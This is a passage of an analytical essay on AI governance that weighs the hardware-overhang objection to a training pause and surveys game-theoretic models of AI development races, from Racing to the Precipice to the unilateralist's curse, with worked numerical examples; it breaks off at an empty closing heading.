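Even a ban that holds could cause trouble when it ends. Hardware overhang, the computing power that builds up during a pause, is the usual reason. The argument goes as follows:

1. A pause stops developers from training larger models but lets chipmakers carry on.
2. Each year a dollar buys more computation, and factories add more chips to the world's stock.
3. Researchers may also keep finding better algorithms that nobody is yet allowed to use at full scale.
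4. When the pause ends, developers can immediately afford a much more powerful training run than the last legal one.
5. Abilities that would have arrived over several years arrive within months, so people have less time to test each model and adapt to it.

In a 2023 essay against a pause, Nora Belrose argued that researchers make AI safe much as engineers make cars safe, by building something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. A pause would leave researchers experimenting on old models. A sudden jump afterwards, or "fast takeoff", would leave them too little time to fix the new ones, and might give immense power to whoever controlled the first few.

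Belrose expected any realistic pause to leave hardware research alone, because graphics chips have so many other uses that restricting them would be politically hard. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. Lifting the pause gradually would help, but Belrose doubted that politicians would do it carefully. Even if they did, the computing power that developers could legally use would grow faster than it would have without a pause.

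Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the same idea in February 2023 to argue for building AGI soon. He wrote in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that he preferred a gradual transition to a sudden one, and that an early arrival would probably lead to a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". The LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond* reproduces the passage.

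Some readers thought the reverse was true. One commenter pointed out that if AGI came very soon, developers would not yet be using all the computing power they could buy, so the unused reserve would be at its largest. Another took Altman to mean that after a ten-year delay, AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The readers disagreed partly because "overhang" can mean either existing chips that sit idle or chips that a developer could buy by spending more.

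### The search for earlier jumps

If bans tend to store up progress, other technologies should show it. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, looked for cases where a steady trend paused because of an outside cause, such as a law or a war, and then fast growth returned it to the old trend, driven by some input that had kept improving. Heninger examined several hundred graphs from 135 entries in the Santa Fe Institute's database of technology costs and output and 21 of AI Impacts' own case studies.

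No technology fully fitted the pattern of a banned technology that became cheaper, and the fastest growth often had a different explanation. Progress in optical cables stalled because the next generation needed three difficult changes at once, and then it caught up with its old trend. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, as physicists exhausted one design and invented another. Nothing like a ban had held back either technology.

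The closest match in the original study was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it rose little until 1963, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car took the record, which then rose very fast for two years. It didn't quite return to its old trend, but progress soon stopped again.

Heninger also considered bans that governments had later lifted. The United States prohibited alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while factories in general became much more efficient. No good price series covers the whole period, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in cost. Nuclear power is an indirect comparison. Its supporters think lighter regulation could cut construction costs tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s, but none of them expects the millionfold fall that extending the old trend would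 imply.

A reader then suggested a military example, the nearest thing to an overhang created by an arms treaty. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped most battleship building for over a decade. Countries found ways around the limits: American designers got more out of each ton, Italy misreported its ships' weight, and Japan eventually left the treaty. Aircraft, which the treaty didn't restrict, kept improving, and when the United States rearmed, it built carriers to use them. By the reader's count, which gave small carriers less weight, its carrier fleet grew about eightfold during World War II.

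Heninger found that the US Navy's total tonnage rose from about 2 million in 1940 to 11 million in 1945. That looks like an overhang, and Italy's navy may show something similar, but no other great power's does. The tonnage figures are also poor, because they mix warships with supply vessels and may be wrong by a factor of ten in places. A naval historian objected that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and would not have built them in peacetime with or without the treaty. Heninger accepted that the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation.

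Nuclear testing, which Heninger didn't examine, is a more striking case. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and in 1962 countries carried out 178 tests, compared with 116 in 1958. Weapons designers had kept working during the moratorium and had a backlog to test. But the burst of testing doesn't show that weapons ended up more advanced than they would have been without the moratorium.

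Heninger gave several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. After scientists paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1974, strict guidelines replaced the pause, and parts of them remain. Investors and students also leave a field that governments have closed, and students are slow to come back. If the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for its most important input, progress on that input slows too.

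The negative result is weaker than you might expect from several hundred graphs, because most of those technologies were never banned and so can't show what happens when a ban ends. Perhaps half a dozen cases are useful, and the data on alcohol and warships are bad. These cases suggest that a technology doesn't automatically return to its old trend after a ban, but they can't rule out a partial jump for AI, especially since in the two best matches an input, the jet engine or the aircraft, kept improving for other customers.

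Computer chips could be such an input, since games, phones and scientific computing need them too. AI might also differ from cars, ships and aeroplanes because it can help with the research. A large number of AI systems running on stockpiled chips might design their successors.

### What five years of better chips would add

Suppose governments stop all large training runs for five years but leave chipmakers alone, and hardware price-performance improves by a factor of 1.37 a year. At the end, the same budget buys

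1.37⁵ ≈ 4.8

times as much computation. That is slightly less than one year's growth in the compute used to train leading language models, which is fivefold by Epoch AI's estimate. Without a pause, five more years at the same rate would have multiplied training compute by 3,125.

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* gives a rate of 49% a year, which would raise the five-year gain to 7.3 times, with a range of 4.7 to 12.6 across its confidence interval. Better algorithms would make far more difference. If research continued at full speed and tripled training efficiency each year, algorithms alone would contribute a factor of 243 over the same period.

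The table shows how long each gain would have taken at the pace before the pause, when compute grew fivefold and algorithms improved threefold each year, for a combined factor of 15.

| What improves during the five years | Gain from the same budget | Time needed at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1.37 times a year | 4.8 times | 7 months |
| Chips, 1.49 times a year | 7.3 times | 9 months |
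| Chips, 1.37 times, and secret algorithmic research, 1.3 times | 18 times | 13 months |
| Chips, 1.37 times, and open algorithmic research, 3 times | about 1,170 times | 2 years 7 months |

In every row, AI is still less advanced than it would have been without the pause. The last row shows a jump of more than two and a half years of progress in one training run, but the pause has still delayed that model by over two years. If research stops and only chips improve, the jump is equal to about seven months of progress at the pace before the pause.

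These calculations leave out any increase in spending. A developer that increased its budget tenfold when the pause ended would add another ten months' worth of progress to any row. To catch up almost completely, developers would also have to make up for the missed growth in spending. At 3.5-fold a year, five years of growth would turn a $100 million training run into a $52.5 billion one. Some companies could perhaps raise that much by then, but they might hesitate to risk it on a single run after five years without practice.

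Some critics of a pause reach far higher numbers. One calculation assumes that chips and algorithms each improve fourfold a year and that developers' budgets double every year, so a three-year pause ends with a training run 32,000 times larger. If chips instead improve at the measured rate of 1.37 times a year and algorithms at 3 times, the run is about 560 times larger.

### Chips that pile up

Price-performance determines what developers can afford, but the chips also have to exist. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. The jump would be spread over those years if developers had to order chips and build data centres after the pause, but they could start within weeks if the data centres were already standing.

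If companies kept spending as much on AI chips each year as they do now, and none wore out, the world's stockpile of AI computing power would be about twelve times larger after five years. If sales of new computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, as they have since 2024, it would be nearly a hundred times larger. But that would take about thirteen times as much spending, even with chips improving 49% a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* already puts investment in AI infrastructure at close to $1 trillion a year.

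Plan A, a detailed proposal from the AI Futures Project, would build such a stockpile on purpose. The United States and China would hold back AI software while adding computing power, because they could then use safer methods that need more of it. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal collapsed, the extra computing power would speed up a runaway cycle of AI improving AI. By its figures, computing power would be 100 times higher by 2033 and 10,000 times higher by 2040, and each tenfold increase would make the cycle about five times faster. A process that would have taken a year would take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

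Plan A would also have companies publish algorithms that they are banned from using, which would give anyone who cheats a ready-made collection of improvements. Each side would place its new data centres where the other could destroy them, to make cheating pointless. Forethought doubts that either side would carry out the destruction, because it would also destroy much of its own economy. Forethought leans towards limiting hardware first and letting software improve slowly.

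Growing computing power could weaken a pause well before its planned end. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause together, with one six months behind the other. At the start, the follower would need twelve months of secret work to catch up with the leader's frozen model. Two years later, it would need less than six because computing power would have kept growing, which leaves the leader less time to notice and respond. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth keeping after about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These figures depend on assumed costs and on computing power doubling every six months. Sales of new AI computing power have recently been doubling every nine months, so the real decline might be slower.

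Controls on chip production, like those Scher and colleagues propose, would prevent most of this build-up. The overhang argument is therefore a good objection to a pause on training alone, but a much weaker one to a ban that also covers chips and research.

### Whether the wait would still be worth it

A jump in AI progress after a pause is bad only if it reduces safety by more than the pause improved it. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities. After a five-year pause, progress might resume at its old rate and stay five years behind, or it might leap to where it would have been without the pause. The article puts the likely outcome somewhere in between. For anyone who thinks AI would otherwise have become lethal during those five years, the pause is worthwhile in both cases, because people would at least be alive to deal with any jump.

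Faster progress after a pause could even reduce some of the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of having a model in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one. It considers a developer that, at full speed, takes 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI better than any human expert, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A one-year pause at the start lowers that chance by almost five percentage points, even if safety researchers learn nothing. This is because the developer uses a fairly safe model during the pause, then has more computing power and spends less time with each of the dangerous ones. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the chance of catastrophe, because the model kept in use is already dangerous.

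But Gan assumes that moving twice as fast through the same improvements doesn't make each improvement more dangerous. Belrose and others who worry about overhangs believe it does, since people have less time to find mistakes. So the calculation shows that a jump isn't necessarily harmful, but not how harmful a real one would be. The 75% figure is also a judgement, which Gan borrowed from the AI Futures Project.

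People who take overhangs very seriously may still prefer a crude pause to none. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the team behind that plan, warns that a badly run slowdown could leave the world worse off, partly because of stockpiled chips. Yet it puts the chance of a great future at 50% with a simple ten-year limit on computing power, compared with 20% with no slowdown and 95% with a well-run Plan A. These are one person's guesses, but the writer has every reason to stress the overhang.

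How much a pause would reduce demand for chips depends on what it forbids. Heninger's point that chipmakers would lose a major customer was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Most AI computing power is outside the leading developers, according to Epoch AI, and the 2026 shortage came largely from people using models. If people could continue using models during a pause, chipmakers would keep many of their customers. A ban that also limited the use of AI would cut demand much further.

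OpenAI's behaviour has made the overhang argument less persuasive. In February 2024, a year after Altman's essay, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking up to $7 trillion to expand chip production. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* noted that even 1% of that sum would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. More chips would enlarge the overhang that Altman had given as a reason to hurry. *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024) reported that Altman told critics they could help "secure our collective future" or write Substack posts about why the effort would fail.

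OpenAI later announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in data centres, and in June 2026 it unveiled its own chip for running models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026). *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the building programme showed that Altman's argument was only an excuse. It adds that racing would not prevent an overhang. Training a model can take far more computing power than running it, so once training ends, the same chips could run many copies.

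Altman may have changed his mind, or he may think that chips in constant use don't count as an overhang. But a data centre that serves customers can be switched to training models, so its chips would still be available for a jump. The inconsistency is a reason to doubt that the argument explains what OpenAI does. It doesn't affect Belrose's version, which depends on how many chips would exist when a pause ended and whether anyone had kept improving the algorithms.

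## What models of AI races say about a single leader

The single-leader claim assumes that a developer far ahead of its rivals would use its lead to take more care. Economists and AI researchers have examined this assumption with game-theoretic models, which specify each competitor's possible choices and how much it values each outcome. The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor can do better by changing only its own choice.

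### Why being first is worth a risk

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how a company that builds a technology first can win market share, attract the best staff and data, and set the industry's standards. Most such advantages fade. RAND contrasts two views of whether AGI would be different. In the first, rivals would invest and imitate until the lead was gone, and the main uncertainty is how long that would take. In the second, the leader might keep its advantage permanently. Today's developers are a few months apart, which fits the first view, but we can't infer from this what would happen with a system that can improve itself.

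A competitor will give up more safety for speed when winning is worth more relative to coming second. Suppose two evenly matched developers can each run or skip a final round of safety tests. A developer that skips the tests while its rival runs them has a 90% chance of finishing first. But if the winner skipped the tests, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. Winning is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20.

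If both developers run the tests, each can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. If only one skips them, it can expect 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 83. So both skip them, and each can expect 0.9 × 60 = 54, less than the 60 from both testing. If coming second were worth 90 instead of 20, a developer whose rival ran the tests could expect 95 from running them too, but only 90 from skipping them.

### The lead divided by the enmity

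Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this reasoning into a model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. They assume that:

- Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. Cutting corners therefore helps a team as much as being more capable.
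- The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team's AI works, that is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by going just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth. If the runner-up lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the runner-up. The two options are equally good when

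*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = Δ / *e*.

If the leader took more care than this, the runner-up would gain by overtaking, while taking less care would add unnecessary risk. Armstrong and colleagues therefore give the leader's safety level as its lead divided by the enmity, with a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. The runner-up could win by lowering its safety to 0.2, but that win would be worth 0.2 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5), so it has no reason to. With a lead of 0.6 and the same enmity, the formula gives 1.2, so the leader takes every precaution. The runner-up would have to lower its safety to 0.4 to win, and that win would be worth 0.4 to it, less than the 0.5 it gets from the leader's victory.

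This result is good support for the single-leader claim, because the leader can take every precaution once its lead is as large as the enmity. But the model measures a lead by the share of precautions the runner-up would have to drop to close it. If taking every precaution adds a year to development, a three-month lead counts as 0.25, and at an enmity of 0.5 the leader takes only half the possible precautions. If it adds two years, the same lead counts as 0.125, and the leader takes only a quarter of them.

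Reducing enmity helps as much as a longer lead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* examines an agreement to share the winner's profits, which makes losing less painful. In theory, such an agreement can often make the race completely safe and leave every company better off, if companies sign before anyone has a clear lead.

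### More teams and more information

The risk also depends on how many teams there are, what they know, and how much capability matters compared with cutting corners (µ). The table applies the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* at an enmity of 0.5. When µ is 1, a team with no capability could match the best one by dropping every precaution. When µ is 4, differences in capability matter much more.

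| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 4 | Five teams, µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 5% | 4% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When capabilities are public, this is because another team is more likely to be close behind the leader. The average lead is µ divided by one more than the number of teams, so it halves when the number of teams rises from two to five. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win when there are five teams.

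Unexpectedly, the teams are safest when they don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. This suggests that openness between developers can make a race more dangerous, though the results for openness are more favorable in later models where competitors can respond to each other.

### When firms race for something they would rather nobody built

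Splitting the same resources among more firms makes a race faster and more dangerous, according to *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom if they do.

A simple lottery helps to explain why having more firms encourages speed over safety. Suppose each firm's chance of winning is its share of the total speed. If one of two equal firms becomes 1% faster, its chance rises from 50% to about 50.25%, a relative improvement of 0.5%. If one of ten equal firms does the same, its chance rises from 10% to about 10.09%, a relative improvement of 0.9%. But making its AI 1% more likely to work safely raises the value of winning by 1% however many rivals it has, so the gain from speed grows relative to the gain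 from safety as more firms join.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

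For example, suppose winning is worth 1, a disaster is worth −10 to everyone, and whoever builds AGI has a 20% chance of causing one. The winner can expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so a firm with no rivals would not build AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, the firm can expect −2 from staying out, which is worse than −1.2. The difference of 0.8 would be the same if a disaster were worth −1,000. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same effect in a model of when to deploy AGI. Everyone suffers the catastrophe no matter who causes it, so making it worse doesn't deter anyone.

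The cancellation depends on the belief that somebody else will build an equally dangerous system. If staying out reduced the rival's chance of disaster from 20% to 10%, the firm's expected payoff would be −1 if it stayed out and −1.2 if it didn't, so it would do better to stay out. The bigger the disaster, the smaller the reduction needed to make staying out worthwhile.

In this model, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer when it arrives, but above the critical number of firms it makes AGI more dangerous. The likely reason is that firms that expect to gain from AGI have something to protect, so they spend more of the extra money on safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This is fairly close to the single-leader claim, although the paper finds that consolidation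 helps only in some circumstances. Limits on chips still delay AGI in this model, even where they make it riskier on arrival.

### Why two rivals may be worse than ten

Polborn reached a different conclusion about numbers a year earlier. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that each player decides how much power, *x*, to allow its technology. Somewhere there is an unknown threshold, and if anyone crosses it, everyone suffers a catastrophe worth −1. If nobody does, the players compete for a prize worth π, and each one's chance of winning is

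*x*^α / (the sum of every player's *x*^α).

The exponent α measures how much stronger technology improves a player's chance of winning. If α is near 0, all players have about the same chance. If it is very large, the player with the strongest technology almost always wins.

The risk depends only on the most powerful technology, so a player behind the leader can catch up without making a catastrophe any more likely. All players therefore end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the player who values the prize most. For the same reason, a player that holds back alone lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer.

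The table shows Polborn's numerical example, in which the risk rises in proportion to *x* and the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe.

| Players | Chance of catastrophe, α = 3 | Chance of catastrophe, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

A sole developer would stay at a completely safe level because it has already won. The danger appears when a second developer enters, then falls as more join, because a little extra power is less likely to decide who wins among many developers, while a catastrophe is just as bad for the one that causes it. These results describe the most cautious equilibrium. There is always another in which every developer is as reckless as possible, since none gains by being careful alone.

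In this model, one developer with no serious rival is the best case and two close competitors are the worst. So a policy of reducing the number of AI developers could backfire if it left two companies, or one in the United States and one in China.

### A developer with no rivals still takes risks

The sole developer in Polborn's model is perfectly safe because it loses nothing by being cautious. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) more realistically assumes that a company earns more as it improves its technology. Each improvement carries some chance of a disaster that ends all profits, and a company can permanently stop making improvements at any time.

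A monopolist in the model keeps developing its AI until the next step would raise its profits by a smaller percentage than the chance of disaster. It would accept a 4% chance of disaster in return for a 5% rise in profits. Two competing companies never stop earlier than that. If each can immediately see when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they go. But if each finds out only after a long delay, they may race for ever, in which case disaster is certain.

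A monopoly is therefore more cautious, but not necessarily safe. A company that weighs only its own profits ignores the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, even if it has no competitors.

### When the laggard can still win

The runner-up in *Racing to the Precipice* gives up if the leader is far enough ahead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, studies a race in which the runner-up might gamble instead. Two states gradually learn about a technology, and the one behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait or use the technology it has. The most powerful version it can build is riskier to use than one it understands better, and only a state that has fully mastered the technology can use it without risk. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's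 payoff by *e*, the enmity between them.

Suppose the laggard expects to lose if it waits. If it acts now, it has a 39% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of achieving nothing. At an enmity of 0.6, waiting costs it 0.6, while acting costs 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.41 on average, so it gambles. At an enmity of 0.2, waiting costs 0.2 and acting costs 0.21, so it waits. (In the full model the laggard might also catch up by waiting, which makes waiting more attractive.)

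Stafford and colleagues conclude that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader when enmity is high and the laggard is capable enough to have a real chance of winning. A laggard that catches up understands the technology better, so it can act more safely. The leader may also take more risks while the laggard is behind, to finish before its rival causes a disaster. A clear lead is safer when enmity is moderate or the laggard is too weak to have much chance.

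So a medium lead may be the most dangerous, because it is large enough to make the follower desperate but too small to make it give up. If governments see the race as a fight for survival, today's followers seem more likely to act desperately than to give up, because they are a few months behind and have capable models of their own.

Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states use their most powerful versions whenever the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Above about 20%, they are much more restrained. So a discovery that cut the chance per attempt from 21% to 16% could make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would start taking a risk they had avoided.

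There is a little experimental evidence about how people behave when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The main analysis included 338 participants. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied.

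The researchers had expected players to be more careful when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% instead of 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. Players tended to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and chose it less often when they were ahead. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and the effect of being ahead was significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about AI companies, but it suggests that one competitor's recklessness encourages another's.

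### The unilateralist's curse

More independent actors can create more danger even if none of them is selfish or wants to win. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, consider a group in which any member can take some action that affects everyone, such as releasing a dangerous model. Each member acts only if it believes the action would do more good than harm. If each has a probability *p* of wrongly believing this about a harmful action, and they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one of *N* members acts is

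1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

The most optimistic actor decides for everyone, however sensible the average actor is. In one of the paper's examples, each member has about a 16% chance of mistakenly acting. The chance that at least one does is 29% with two members, 50% with four, 58% with five and 82% with ten. Even if each actor had only a 1% chance of making the mistake, the chance that at least one of a hundred would do so would be 63%.

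This is probably the best argument for limiting dangerous AI to a few developers, because it doesn't depend on anyone being greedy or malicious. It applies most clearly to actions that nobody can undo, like publishing a model's weights. But AI developers read the same research and hire from one another, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. The chance that somebody acts would then grow more slowly with the number of developers than the formula implies.

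*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, objects that sensible people wouldn't simply follow their own estimate. Someone who finds that nobody else has acted should suspect that the others know something. Bostrom and colleagues accept that perfectly rational actors would take this into account, but doubt that real people would manage the calculation. In one of their examples, members of a group of four should act only if the benefit looks at least as large as a typical error in their estimates.

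They also consider letting one member decide for everyone, for instance the tallest. This works well if height has nothing to do with judgement. But a company may be leading an AI race partly because it worried less about the risks than companies that held back. Giving it the decision would then bring back some of the optimism that the rule was meant to remove.

The curse can also work against a ban. If a treaty needs every major country to join, one government that wrongly thinks the treaty is harmful can block it by refusing.

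### Does holding back hand the lead to someone worse?

People who work at leading developers sometimes argue that if they stopped, someone more careless would take their place. Commenters in the 2018 forum thread made the same argument about obeying a voluntary ban. The argument holds under some conditions, and simple arithmetic shows which ones matter.

Suppose a careful developer would run a 10% risk of disaster if it won, its careless rival would run a 30% risk, and each has an even chance of winning. The overall risk is then 20%. If the careful developer drops out and the rival carries on as before, the risk rises to 30%.

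But suppose that competition forces the careful developer to cut corners until its risk is 25%. The overall risk is then 27.5%, and staying in the race helps much less. If the rival would take more care once nobody was chasing it, and its risk fell to 20%, dropping out would be safer. The choice depends on how careful each developer would be under the pressure of the race, which may be very different from how careful it would like to be.

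The effect of the leader dropping out also depends on how far the second team is ahead of the third. Suppose three teams in *Racing to the Precipice* have known capabilities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3, and an enmity of 0.5. The leader is 0.2 ahead, so its safety level is 0.4. If it drops out, the new leader is 0.5 ahead and can be completely safe. If the last team's capability is 0.7 instead, the new leader is only 0.1 ahead and its safety level falls to 0.2. With three or more teams and random capabilities, the average gap between second and third place is the same as between first and second, so the leader's departure does not change the risk on average.

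If the runner-up drops out, the leader's lead grows, and the race either becomes safer or stays as safe as it was. In this model, a second-place company that keeps racing because it distrusts the leader is one reason the leader cuts corners. But these calculations assume that all teams are equally willing to take risks, so they leave out the difference in character that the argument depends on.

### How rivals respond to restraint

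The abstention argument usually depends on the assumption that rivals will carry on regardless. Polborn's model partly supports this, since one player's restraint doesn't lower the risk if the others remain reckless. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can credibly commit to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too. They also find that a cautious government project could make private companies more careful, so a careful newcomer may help even though more competitors usually increase the risk.

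Whether restraint can last depends on what each side would do if it knew the other would stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers to build whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. In a stag hunt, each prefers to stop if it can be sure that the other will. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, another LessWrong post, works out when an AI race changes from one to the other. If the rival stops, building alone is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, where *W* is the value of winning, *D* is the cost of doom and *q* is its probability. Stopping is worth 0. Stopping is therefore better when

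*q* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

If doom is as bad as winning is good, this requires a probability above 50%. If doom is nine times as bad, 10% is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival. A commenter pointed out that leaders who expect AI to save them from ageing might value winning enormously, which would raise the threshold.

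According to *Racing to Ruin*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Taken at face value, their preferences match those in a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others do. Much of the difficulty in a stag hunt is convincing each side that the other has really stopped, so inspections are more useful than punishment.

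Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. The danger begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research. If the risk beyond that point is low, both firms race. If it is high, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium, but there is one in which the leader waits for its rival to catch up and then both advance no faster than safety research allows. At intermediate levels of risk, both patterns are possible, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

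If the risk beyond the safe level is constant, that middle range runs from (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α. Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers them. If α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the range runs from 0.5 to 1. If *g* rises to 0.9, the range runs from 0.1 to 0.2, so firms will restrain themselves at a much lower level of risk.

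In one example from the middle range, a leader that slows down, finds that its rival never will, and speeds up again ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout. So a leader could lose fairly little by testing whether its rivals would follow, although in this example even a small loss deters a leader that is sure they wouldn't.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to maintain if firms can develop AI models in secret for a while before releasing them, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before anyone notices. *Racing to the Precipice* finds the opposite, that teams are safer when they don't know how close their rivals are. Teams in that paper choose their safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can only push them to take more risk. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other over time, so each has a reason to show restraint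 while the other can see what it is doing.

Racing can also create the careless rival it is supposed to guard against. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too. A company that says it must stay ahead because its rivals won't stop may therefore be giving those rivals a reason to continue.

The abstention argument is strongest for a developer that can stay careful while competing, and whose likely replacement is much more reckless and wouldn't respond to restraint. It is weakest for a developer whose nearest rivals are about as careful as it is. The argument covers only two options, quitting alone and carrying on, and leaves out offering to stop if others do.

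### Where the models agree and what they leave out

In nearly every model, development is more dangerous with rivals than with a single developer that has no competition. The danger also grows when developers care more about beating a rival. Stafford and colleagues found that most factors could increase or decrease the risk, but that enmity either increased it or had no effect.

The models disagree about nearly every case between a single developer and many competing ones. Adding competitors raises the risk in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model but lowers it in Polborn's. A longer lead is always at least as safe as a shorter one in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it can provoke the laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model. Support for a developer with no real rivals is therefore much firmer than support for one that is merely ahead, which is the situation so far.

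Developers in the race models also know how dangerous their choices are, and real developers may not. Polborn mentions an early hydrogen bomb test that was two and a half times as powerful as expected because its designers had thought one isotope in the fuel was nearly inert. A developer that made a similar mistake might not use even a lead of several years to take more precautions, because it would see no need for them.

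The models also leave out theft. In the example with an enmity of 0.5, if a rival stole enough to cut the lead from 0.6 to 0.1, the leader's safety level would fall from 1 to 0.2. A leader that spends its extra time on testing but neglects security could suddenly lose that time.

*Racing to the Precipice* also leaves out what the winner does with its power. It counts a working AI as a success for the team that built it, and it doesn't include people outside the race.

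Most of the models also let developers choose their own level of safety, with no regulator. Adding a regulator to *Racing to the Precipice* lets the leader be much safer. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level was only 0.4. If the law forbids anyone to go below 0.7, the leader can raise its level to 0.9, because the runner-up would have to break the law to overtake it. A small lead then gives nearly full safety, provided that someone can check that the runner-up obeys the law.

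## How leading developers have used their lead

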